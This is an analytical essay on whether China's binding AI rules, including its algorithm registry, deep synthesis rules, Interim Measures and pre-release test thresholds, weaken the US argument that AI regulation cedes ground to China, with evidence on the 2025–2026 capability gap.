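# Whether China's own AI regulations undercut the claim that US rules cede ground

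## The claim about ceding ground, and what China's rules require

American opponents of binding rules on artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that regulation cedes ground, meaning that it would slow US companies and let China take or extend a lead. They make this argument whenever Congress or the White House considers testing or licensing frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Critics of the argument point to China. It has had binding national rules on algorithms and AI since 2022, which are heavier than anything Washington has adopted, and its companies narrowed the gap with American ones over the same years. The strength of that answer depends heavily on what the Chinese rules require and whom they cover.

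Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, gave an early version of the claim at a Senate hearing in May 2023. When a senator asked what could go wrong with a new federal agency for AI, Altman replied that it might "slow down American industry" so much that China or another rival would advance more quickly, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI*. He still supported regulation, and earlier in the hearing had proposed an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", independent audits, and tests that a model must pass before release. His emphasis had shifted two years later, when he told another Senate hearing that the American lead was "not a huge amount of time" and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

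President Donald Trump made the claim more bluntly. On 21 May 2026 he called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (PBS, 2026). According to Lawfare, the order would have set up a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before their release. Trump signed a slimmer version on 2 June. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes that the main change was a review of thirty days instead of ninety (*Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, 2026). His article is also a leading statement of the critics' reply to the claim. Trump was still making the argument in September. When the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic called for the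 industry to slow down, Trump answered, "Whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026).

China has also been used to argue the opposite, that the United States loses ground by failing to regulate. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, quotes Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who announced plans to regulate AI that year and called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation". Schumer worried that a rival would "write the rules of the road".

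People mean different things when they say that regulation cedes ground. The broadest claim is that a country cannot keep up if it has binding regulation of any kind. Trump's remarks in May come close to this, though he acknowledged in September that "we can put guardrails". A single country that regulated heavily and still kept pace would refute this broad claim.

A more careful objector says that a particular rule would cause delays. Ninety days is a long wait when rival companies release models every few months, and Fortune (2026) noted that a review longer than thirty days might have seemed too burdensome for such a competitive industry. China's record alone cannot settle this, because the answer depends on how long a given rule delays a model and at what stage of its development.

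The claim also has a comparative version, in which American rules would handicap only the United States because they would restrict something China does not. Judging this version requires knowing what China's rules do and don't cover.

### The recommendation algorithm rules

China has issued more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator whose main job is controlling online content, led the drafting of the three foundational ones. Sheehan found that the CAC typically writes the draft, often with experts from think tanks attached to other ministries. It then has those ministries co-sign the rule, which gives them a stake in it and provides more staff to enforce it.

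The first of the three, the recommendation algorithm rules, came out on 31 December 2021 and took effect on 1 March 2022, so writers date them to either year. The rules do not use the words "artificial intelligence", but they apply to anyone who uses algorithms to provide online information services in mainland China. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a translation from a Stanford University project, lists personalised feeds, rankings, search filters, systems that dispatch work, and systems that generate content among the algorithm types covered. The rules therefore apply to both short-video feeds and the software that assigns orders to food couriers.

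Many of the duties concern the Communist Party's control over what people in China can read, say and share. Providers must "uphold mainstream value orientations" and fill prominent places, such as front pages and lists of trending searches, with suitable material. A good deal of the rest would be familiar to a consumer lawyer in Europe or America. Under Article 17, providers must let users turn off recommendations or stop targeting based on their personal characteristics, and must let them delete the tags the system has attached to them. Article 21 bars sellers from using a customer's habits to set unreasonably different prices. Article 20 requires platforms that dispatch workers to protect their pay and rest, including in the design of the algorithms that assign jobs, pay and hours. Providers also may not build models that lead users into addiction or overspending.

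On paper the penalties are light. For breaches of the switch-off duty and some other duties, regulators first issue a warning and order a correction. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000) and suspend its information updates. A large platform has more to fear from the suspension than from the fine. Breaches of the articles on prices and workers carry no fine of their own, and the authorities deal with them under other laws. The CAC followed up in April 2022 by sending its provincial offices an enforcement order, which DigiChina published in English as *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action*.

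### The deep synthesis rules

"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese term for AI-generated or AI-altered text, sound, images and video. Sheehan writes that the technology company Tencent promoted the term as a more innocuous name for deepfakes. The CAC and two ministries issued the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the rules took effect on 10 January 2023. The definition in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), an English copy in an archive of AI laws, includes question-and-answer dialogue, so the rules covered online chatbots from the start.

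The duties apply to service providers and to their "technical supporters", the companies that supply them with models or tools. A provider must verify each user's real identity, for instance through a mobile or identity-card number, before letting them publish anything. It must also review both user inputs and the system's outputs, and report illegal material to the authorities.

Providers must mark all output in a way that does not interfere with its use. They must also add a conspicuous label if the output might mislead the public, as with a cloned voice, a swapped face or text that imitates a human writer. Nobody may remove either label. If a tool edits faces or voices, its provider must prompt users to tell the person whose face or voice is being edited and get that person's consent. A short article on training data requires companies to keep the data secure and follow the law on personal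 information.

App stores must check that a deep synthesis service's security assessment and filing are in order, and must act against services that break the rules, removing them if necessary. This means the CAC doesn't have to pursue every small developer itself.

### The Interim Measures

China issued its rules for generative AI services, the Interim Measures, in July 2023, and they took effect that August. They most directly affect the companies that compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and their scope matters more to the claim that US rules cede ground than anything else in Chinese AI law.

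In the translation by Han Kun Law Offices (2023), a Chinese law firm, Article 2 covers any service that uses generative AI to produce text, pictures, sound, video or other material for the public in mainland China. The same article exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size, experiment on it, let its own engineers use it or sell it only abroad, without any obligation to the CAC under the Interim Measures. Other laws, such as the one on personal information, still apply. Selling access to a model instead of a finished app does not exempt a company, because Article 22 defines providers to include those who offer a service through a programming interface, according to the Library of Congress (2023) summary.

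The duties in the Interim Measures apply when a service is offered to the Chinese public. An American rule that covered training or internal use would therefore restrict activity that the Measures do not.

What counts as "public" is less clear in practice. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. Industry insiders suggested that officials read "public" rather broadly and may include some products meant only for business customers. The article also cites a count by the Chinese news outlet 36kr, which found 305 models in the country in May 2024, only about 45% of them registered. This is weak evidence of evasion, because academic research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to put them online.

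Companies covered by the rules must make sure their services uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism and harmony, and do not produce content that incites subversion of state power. They must also take steps against discrimination. For training data, Article 7 requires lawful sources, respect for intellectual property, and consent or another legal basis for using any personal information. Providers must work to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of the data, whereas the April 2023 draft had required them to ensure these qualities. If a service produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model, for instance through further training, and report the matter. The labelling duties carry over from the deep synthesis rules.

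Article 17 adds a security assessment and a filing, but only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". Bit Wise found that officials generally apply this phrase to all public-facing generative AI, including ordinary chatbots and image generators, although it sounds limited to political or social media products.

### Filing with the registry

All three rules require companies to file in the same government database, the algorithm registry, which the CAC set up under the recommendation algorithm rules. A company must file if its service meets the test just described, the power to sway public opinion or mobilise people. Under the 2022 rules, a provider must file within ten working days of launching its service, so the registry at first recorded services that were already running.

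A company must first register itself. According to a law-firm guide on Mondaq, CAC staff manually approve its details before it can enter any information about the algorithm, including its name, type, launch date and area of use. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, examined screenshots in the registry's user manual and found that the company must also name every dataset, open-source or self-built, on which it trained the model, and give the source of each. It must also state whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal information.

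The company also writes a security self-assessment and uploads it as a PDF with the form. The Chinese title uses *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security", so the title alone does not make clear what the company has to assess. The public never sees these documents. Sheehan and Du thought the assessments might deal with control over public expression, given the purpose of the rules, but could also cover the misuse of generative models or deliberate attacks on them. They could not tell whether the assessments were cursory or thorough.

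If the documents are complete, the CAC has thirty working days to accept the filing, issue a number and publish an entry. The provider must then display the number on its site or app, and has ten working days to report any later change.

Very little of this reaches the public. The first thirty entries, released in August 2022, were usually a single page with six short answers. The entry for the trending-search list on Weibo, a social media platform, described a sum of three kinds of popularity multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient", which an outsider could more or less have guessed. The government does not seem to get the code either. Sheehan and Du concluded that filing did not give officials direct access to the algorithms, contrary to what some observers had assumed. Early on, officials might not have known how to use such access. In one meeting, staff of ByteDance, the owner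 of TikTok, reportedly resorted to "metaphors and simplified language" to explain their systems. Sheehan writes that by 2026, years of such meetings had given the regulators a much better understanding of the technology.

One app may need several filings because companies must register each algorithm separately. A news app, for example, might need one entry for the algorithm that personalises its feed and another for the one that filters content. Some companies have had to make more than five filings for the same app. A company may also file separately for different roles. Baidu, the search company, has one filing for its ERNIE model as the provider of a consumer app and website, and another as technical supporter for the products it sells to businesses.

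A second, much more demanding procedure for generative AI has developed alongside the registry. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe the resulting "dual filing", in which companies file the algorithm with the central CAC and the generative AI service with its provincial office. The lawyers told Bit Wise that the algorithm filing is largely a formality. For the service filing, a company submits its blocked keywords, its data annotation rules and its own test questions. It then opens test accounts so that officials can try the model before the public does, and it may have to retrain the model several times before they are satisfied. These requirements follow from Article 17, although little in its text suggests them.

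Scholars have disagreed about what to call this pre-release testing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reported that many companies now merely register their assessments, while Sheehan thought that regulators were in effect running a licensing system, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. The evidence in Bit Wise fits Sheehan's reading better, at least for products aimed at the public. But the interviewees contradicted one another on points as basic as who starts the process, and they described procedures that kept changing.

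Many services have still been accepted. The CAC had accepted 190 models by August 2024. The total reached 796 generative AI services at the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and 988 by 30 June, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a page from AppInChina, a company that helps foreign developers enter the Chinese market. By then, another 598 applications had completed a separate registration for products that run directly on a model someone else had already filed. The algorithm registry is larger. It had 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies by April 2025, according to Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry*. None of these figures gives a failure rate, because the CAC publishes only the filings it accepts. A company that falls short does not formally fail but adjusts its model and tries again, sometimes for a long time.

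## The case that China's rules undercut the claim

Sheehan published the fullest version of the critics' reply on 3 June 2026, the day after Trump signed the slimmer order. He argues that China has had the world's most burdensome AI regulations for four years and in that time has "largely caught up" with the United States in AI. He concludes that a country can regulate AI and still compete in it.

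Sheehan writes that regulation did not cause China to catch up and that Washington should not simply imitate Beijing. He offers only a counterexample to the idea that binding rules always make a country fall behind in the race, since China has such rules and did not fall behind. Chinese companies might still have moved faster without the rules, and Sheehan accepts that testing requirements slowed them at first.

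"Four years" is a slight overstatement. The 2022 rules mainly covered feeds, rankings and similar features. The heaviest duties on language model developers came with the Interim Measures in August 2023, so the relevant test has lasted about three years.

### What companies must do before release

Sheehan supports his first premise with figures on pre-release testing. Companies ask a model thousands of questions on "sensitive" political and social topics, and it must give "correct" answers to at least 90 percent of them. They screen the training data in a similar way. These figures come from a technical standard that supports the Interim Measures. A national cybersecurity standards committee issued the first version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A revised version with the same English title and main thresholds, the State Administration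 for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), has been in force as a national standard since November 2025.

A company first writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Eight of these come under "core socialist values" and range from inciting subversion to promoting pornography, and nine are forms of discrimination. The rest include copyright infringement, defamation, privacy breaches and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The company then draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

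Sheehan's figure is therefore right, but "correct" is a loose word for what the standard measures. A model can pass with a bland or evasive answer instead of reciting an approved one. Most of the questions also do not have to be political. The standard requires at least 50 questions for each of the eight risks under core socialist values, or 400 out of 2,000.

A separate test stops companies from passing by making the model refuse every sensitive question. Companies keep two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer, and sample at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first sample and no more than 5 percent of the second. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs".

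The data rules work in a similar way. Before collecting from a website or dataset, a company must sample it, and may not use it if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". Staff later check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and 96 percent must be clean. Software also checks at least a tenth of the training data, and 98 percent of that sample must be clean.

The standard is formally less strict than these numbers make it seem. An online catalogue of Chinese standards classes the State Administration for Market Regulation text as "recommended", and the sampling methods are in an appendix marked "for reference". Under the TC260 version, a company that missed a requirement could explain why and set out a plan to meet it. But Bit Wise found that officials also test the model themselves and can keep it offline until they are satisfied, so a company has good reason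 to treat the thresholds as binding.

Companies may do much more than the minimum. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the CAC required 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. These figures are at least ten times those in the standard. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* reproduces the passage. The Journal's Stu Woo later reported that specialised agencies had sprung up to help companies pass.

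In 2023, waiting for approval probably hurt Chinese companies more than testing did. In May, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said the company was waiting for the government to approve its chatbot, Ernie Bot, according to Gulf Today's *China goes slow on AI momentum* (2023). By July, China had almost 80 AI models but no chatbot open to the general public. ChatGPT had more than 100 million monthly users, whose inputs helped OpenAI improve it, as BusinessLIVE's *China puts stick in spokes of AI rollout wheel* (2023) pointed out. Chinese companies were missing out on that feedback as well as the revenue.

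Regulators granted the first approvals at the end of August 2023, to companies including Baidu, SenseTime, Zhipu AI and Baichuan (Jiang, *Baidu, SenseTime open AI chatbots to the public*). Sheehan writes that some companies waited several months and that others looked at the requirements and moved into industrial applications instead, though he does not say how many. Approvals later sped up, and by the time regulators had approved 188 models, they were averaging more than one a day (Jiang, *More than 600 million on mainland now use LLMs*).

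### How American rules compare

Trump's June 2026 order is much less demanding than China's rules. Companies can decline the thirty-day review, and the order includes nothing like China's question banks or data screening.

The state laws are binding, but their requirements differ. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Neither law requires official approval before a company releases a model.

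The subject matter differs too. California's law requires companies to plan for an AI system that escapes human control or causes a large number of deaths, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*. Scott Singer, a colleague of Sheehan's at Carnegie, told the newspaper that China's rules focus more on information control and data protection. He also said that OpenAI and Alibaba face quite different legal requirements for testing before release. Sheehan's first premise is sound on that point. A Chinese company must do more before offering a chatbot to the public than any of these American measures requires.

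### How far China has caught up

The second premise is harder to check, because the size of the gap depends on who measures it and how. A January 2025 release by DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese start-up, changed most people's minds. Sheehan names the company's V3 model, but R1, a reasoning model built on V3, set off the alarm. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) called R1 one of the best open-source generative models in the world. Sheehan puts the resulting fall in American technology stocks at hundreds of billions of dollars, while *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) puts it at $1 trillion.

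Government testers were less impressed than investors. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. In November 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model up to then, but still behind the leading American models.

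The most careful public estimate comes from CAISI (2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields and estimated that it trailed American models by about eight months. By DeepSeek's own figures, the lag was about two months. CAISI chose the benchmarks in advance, and two were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train for the test. V4 came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics, scoring 97 percent against 100 on one competition set, but it solved only 32 percent of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 71 percent for GPT-5.5.

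Then, in July, Moonshot released Kimi K3. It ranked third in the world on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and beat both in front-end coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that China lagged by six to eight months. But British and American government testers found K3 well behind on hacking. That result fits an earlier British estimate that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

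Some analysts measure the gap as a percentage of performance. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. These figures can't be converted into months, and a percentage gap can shrink just because the best models are all nearing the top score on a test.

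The best-supported estimate for 2026 is that Chinese companies lag by roughly four to eight months, less in some kinds of coding and more in hacking. The gap may be widening again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months. So "largely caught up" is fair if it means that China went from years behind to months behind, but Chinese companies have not caught up in every area.

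The size of the lag also helps in judging the narrower objection that a particular rule would cause too much delay. Compared with a lag of about six months, a ninety-day review is long and a thirty-day review is fairly short. Both figures overstate how much a review would slow a company down, because the company can keep developing its next model while officials test the last one.

### Why the rules did not stop it

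Sheehan's main explanation is that policy matters far less than money, skilled researchers and computing power. He writes that China produces more leading AI researchers than any other country, and that companies such as Alibaba have the engineers to build at scale. US companies have far more money and computing power, which Sheehan says helped them regain some of their advantage in the year before he wrote. He cites the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model as an example.

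Events since then mostly fit this account. In November 2026 the threat to Chinese developers came from Washington's chip controls. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Nobody has publicly attributed a comparable delay to the CAC since 2023.

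The second part of the explanation is how China wrote its rules. Officials describe the approach as *xiao, kuai, ling*, or "small, fast, flexible". They issued rules on specific problems instead of one comprehensive law, reused tools such as the algorithm registry from one rule to the next, and left much of the detail to technical standards. Companies help write those standards. Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business and DeepSeek all helped draft the State Administration for Market Regulation standard, which sets a test that their own models must pass.

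The revisions show some of this flexibility. The 2024 text told providers to act against users, such as by suspending them, after three forbidden inputs in a row or five in a day. The 2025 text lets each provider set the number. Sheehan's own history of Chinese AI policy, written with Singer for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), describes 2022 to early 2025 as a period when Beijing loosened restrictions to help growth. That fits "flexible" well but is harder to reconcile with "most burdensome".

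The point about fundamentals matters more for the American debate. If money, talent and chips decide most of the outcome, light testing rules are unlikely to make US companies lose their lead. The point about design is more of a warning, because it implies that slow or clumsy rules could do real damage. Sheehan accepts this, and writes that many proposals would bury companies in paperwork without reducing risk.

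### The earlier argument from Chinese weakness

Three years before Sheehan's essay, other critics reached a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite premise. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in Foreign Affairs in June 2023, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that the United States could regulate AI because China was too far behind to take advantage. According to a summary by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Toner worked, she considered the fears about China "overblown" because Chinese systems lagged and relied heavily on American research.

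Chinese researchers told the three authors that their country's language models were at least two or three years behind. Much Chinese work reproduced or adjusted research published abroad, and the authors compared China to a slower cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream. If the leaders slowed down, China probably would too. Of the Chinese models they studied, 17 used chips from Nvidia, an American company, and only three used Chinese chips.

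They saw Chinese regulation as a further handicap, and thought that rules as heavy-handed as the April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures could prove "a real impediment". Developers could not reliably keep a model away from forbidden subjects without making it less useful. One Chinese chief executive joked that the models were not even allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine recall the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The CAC later softened the draft.

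DeepSeek's success undermined much of this argument within twenty months. China's lag had shrunk from years to months, and censorship had not stopped a Chinese company from building a model that people around the world wanted to use. Anyone who had supported American regulation only because China was far behind now needed another reason.

The slipstream argument has held up better. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, which means training its own model on their outputs. Sheehan links China's reliance on distillation to its shortage of computing power, and one estimate puts China's computing power at about a tenth of America's. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) relays a version of the slipstream argument that likens the two countries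 to a speedboat and a water skier, though China now follows much more closely than when the argument was first made.

The two cases cannot both be fully right. If China has caught up on its own resources, it is not too weak to exploit an American slowdown and could overtake the United States. Both cases can hold only if China has come close to the frontier by following the United States. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, offer a way to test this. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes, and ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. The larger the derived part, the less ground an American slowdown would cede.

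Critics who combine the cases in this way weaken their own argument, though. If China depends on American models, its progress shows that a heavily regulated country can follow the leader closely, but it is weaker evidence of how regulation would affect the leader. This is less of a problem for Sheehan's argument than for most, because the American rules he defends are much lighter than China's and would barely slow the leader.

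## The case that China's rules leave the claim standing

Sheehan's counterexample works only if China's rules are a real burden and resemble what Americans propose for their own companies. Both points are open to doubt. China could also have caught up even if its rules held it back, so its progress doesn't prove that the rules did no harm.

### How heavy the rules are in practice

Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the Interim Measures "offer little protective value to the Chinese public" and mainly help the industry. Chinese officials and judges answer to the leadership, so they tend to enforce a rule as strictly as they think the leadership wants. They look for clues in a new rule's wording and in how it changed from the draft. In Zhang's view, the Measures showed regulators, courts and investors that the leadership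 wanted AI to grow.

Much of the text repeats older laws without making them more precise. For instance, it forbids companies to infringe intellectual property when they train a model but does not define infringement. By early 2024 the authorities had approved more than 40 models and related applications, and had not used any of the AI rules to hold a Chinese AI company liable for infringing someone's rights. The courts also favored the industry. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court granted copyright in a picture a user had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the judge later said that protecting such pictures would encourage people to use AI. American courts and the US Copyright Office have generally refused to grant copyright in such pictures.

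Zhang contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover, and with the copyright, privacy and defamation lawsuits against American companies. She concludes that China's approach may give its companies a short-term advantage. Zhang (2023), in *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand*, had already called Chinese regulation "an enabler, rather than an impediment". Zhang is right to include lawsuits, because Sheehan compares regulations, and much of the legal burden on companies in the United States comes from the courts.

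If Zhang is right, China is a poor example of a heavily regulated country that kept pace. But she also describes China as the only country that requires companies to get approval before launching generative AI services that can shape public opinion, and she concedes that the rules have increased compliance costs. The leniency she documents mostly concerns copyright, privacy and other private rights, so it is compatible with strict control of political content, the part of the system that Sheehan's test figures describe.

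Her evidence also stops in early 2024, and China has added rules since then. Labelling rules took effect in September 2025 and are now backed by a mandatory national standard, according to Chambers and Partners, a legal directory. In December 2025 regulators proposed rules for companion chatbots. The New York Times reports that the proposed rules would require companies to build emotional profiles of users so that they can step in when someone shows signs of self-harm.

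Enforcement has also increased. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a shift from writing rules to active supervision, and Bird & Bird's *China TMT* reports special enforcement actions by the CAC's Shanghai office in late 2025. When the start-up Zhipu AI applied to list in Hong Kong, it warned investors that regulators might not always find it compliant.

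Zhang partly anticipated the tighter rules. In *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, an interview in The Strategist about her book on Chinese technology regulation, she said that policy repeatedly cycles between easing and tightening, and that a lax approach could lead to a crisis later. Her thesis fits 2023 and early 2024 better than it fits 2026, when Chinese companies faced tighter rules but were still only months behind the leaders.

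Her argument is also a problem for opponents of American regulation. If a government can write and enforce binding rules lightly enough that they help its companies, then a country does not necessarily cede ground by adopting binding rules.

### Loosening when behind

Another objection is that China relaxed its rules when it thought it was losing. The best evidence is how the Interim Measures changed in the three months between the April 2023 draft and the final text. Zhang and the Library of Congress describe most of the changes below. The phrase about development comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023).

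| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption | Exempt unless the company offers the service to the public in mainland China |
| Security assessment | All providers, before offering a service to the public | Only services able to sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Training data and outputs | Provider must ensure truth and accuracy | Provider must take reasonable steps to improve them |
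| Model that produces illegal content | Provider must fix it within three months | No deadline |
| Profiling of users | Forbidden | No general ban, but limits on keeping and sharing users' inputs |
| Users who misuse the service | Provider must suspend them or end the service, even for breaches of social or commercial ethics | Provider may warn them or limit functions, and only for illegal acts |
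| Stated aim | Mainly control | "Equal importance to development and security" |

The data rule probably mattered most. Early Chinese models drew on open models such as Meta's Llama, which had been trained on sites like Reddit and Wikipedia that contain material China censors. The New York Times reports that the draft required all sources of training data to comply with China's information controls, which would have set companies back by months. The final text focused on models' public output, though the later technical standard restored some of the strictness.

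Other changes had less effect than they seemed to. In practice, officials still assessed almost every public chatbot, and the duty to uphold core socialist values remained in force.

The softening followed a campaign from outside the CAC. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The CAC had written the draft alone, but six other bodies signed the final version. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed second, a mark of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy.

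Singer and Sheehan see this as part of a longer cycle in which China's leaders loosen control to encourage growth when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong. From 2017 to early 2020, the state invested heavily in AI and regulated it little. It then cracked down from 2020 to late 2022, when Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition and the economy seemed able to absorb the damage. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and the CAC wrote its first rules on algorithms.

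ChatGPT ended that confidence, and from late 2022 to early 2025 the government softened its generative AI rules and put off a comprehensive AI law to let its companies catch up. DeepSeek's success then restored confidence, and signs of tighter control returned. Officials in DeepSeek's home province reportedly began to screen its potential investors, and some of its employees handed in their passports. But the economy was weak this time, so Singer and Sheehan were unsure how far the tightening would go.

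Beijing acted as if some regulation would make China lose ground. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese legal scholar, titled her analysis of the final Measures with a phrase common in Party circles, which Singer and Sheehan translate as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." The government also began to assess the likely economic effects of new rules before issuing them. The comprehensive law has still not appeared. Tan (2026) writes in *China's AI Regulation Shift* that the government dropped it from the 2025 legislative schedule in favour of narrower rules.

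But this is evidence of what officials believed, and they had reasons besides American competition to treat businesses leniently. Economic growth had fallen to 3.1 percent in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, and the strict Covid lockdowns had set off protests.

The loosening was also limited. The Interim Measures were softer than a draft that never took effect, but they still gave language model developers more duties than a year earlier. Beijing kept requiring approval before launch throughout the period when it was most anxious about falling behind. Its conduct suggests that it saw regulation as a burden worth limiting, and one that was easier to bear when its companies were strong. By that reasoning, the country in the lead has more room to regulate than the country behind it, which is nearly the opposite of Trump's argument in May.

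### Rules on products and limits on development

China's rules apply mainly to public services and leave companies free to train new models. Robin Li of Baidu said in January 2024 that China had 238 large language models, of which only about 40 had approval. Zhang treats the other models, along with industrial uses and research, as a gap in oversight. Someone worried about American competitiveness would take the same gap to mean that China has never tested what happens when a government limits development itself.

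In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, outlaw systems that show listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). The CAC's rules contain nothing similar. A Chinese company that fails a content test can adjust its model and try again, whereas an American company under a pause could not build its next advanced model.

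The closest evidence on how limits on development affect companies comes from US chip controls, which restrict what Chinese companies can train. Moonshot warned that losing overseas computing power could double the time between its major releases, which suggests that such limits slow a company down far more than a content test does.

House Speaker Mike Johnson argued in September 2026 that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, says he often hears the argument that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't do so unless China does, and that China won't.

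The last premise got some support that month. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking the industry to slow down. China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering", and the Global Times called it a "Cold War script". Xi Jinping visited Washington later in the month, and the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) notes that neither side agreed to slow down. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) points out that even the Party journal Qiushi, which warned in November that AI could threaten human survival, did not call for a slowdown.

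The refusal is less firm than it looks, though. Amodei's essay also asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips to China and to crack down on smuggling, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that the official attacks focused overwhelmingly on how Amodei and others talk about China, and only lightly on slowing down. Outside government, many Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives or thought the plan unworkable, but some influential policy experts told Sheehan and Zhuang in conversation that they were interested in slowing development as one response to the risks. Their interest falls well short of a commitment, and an American pause in late 2026 would have been unilateral.

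Most American rules, however, are not pauses. The voluntary thirty-day review and the state laws in California and New York let companies keep developing models. Sunstein (2026), in *AI Regulation and the China Question*, argues that the objection about China depends on the kind of regulation. Americans get cleaner air from the Clean Air Act whatever China does, so nobody says the United States should go without one until China passes its own. A rule against chatbots that harm American children is similar. But a pause meant to stop anyone from building an uncontrollable AI loses much of its benefit if a Chinese company builds one anyway. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), writing for Lawfare, likewise argue that Washington can regulate AI at home without stifling competition, as China and European states do.

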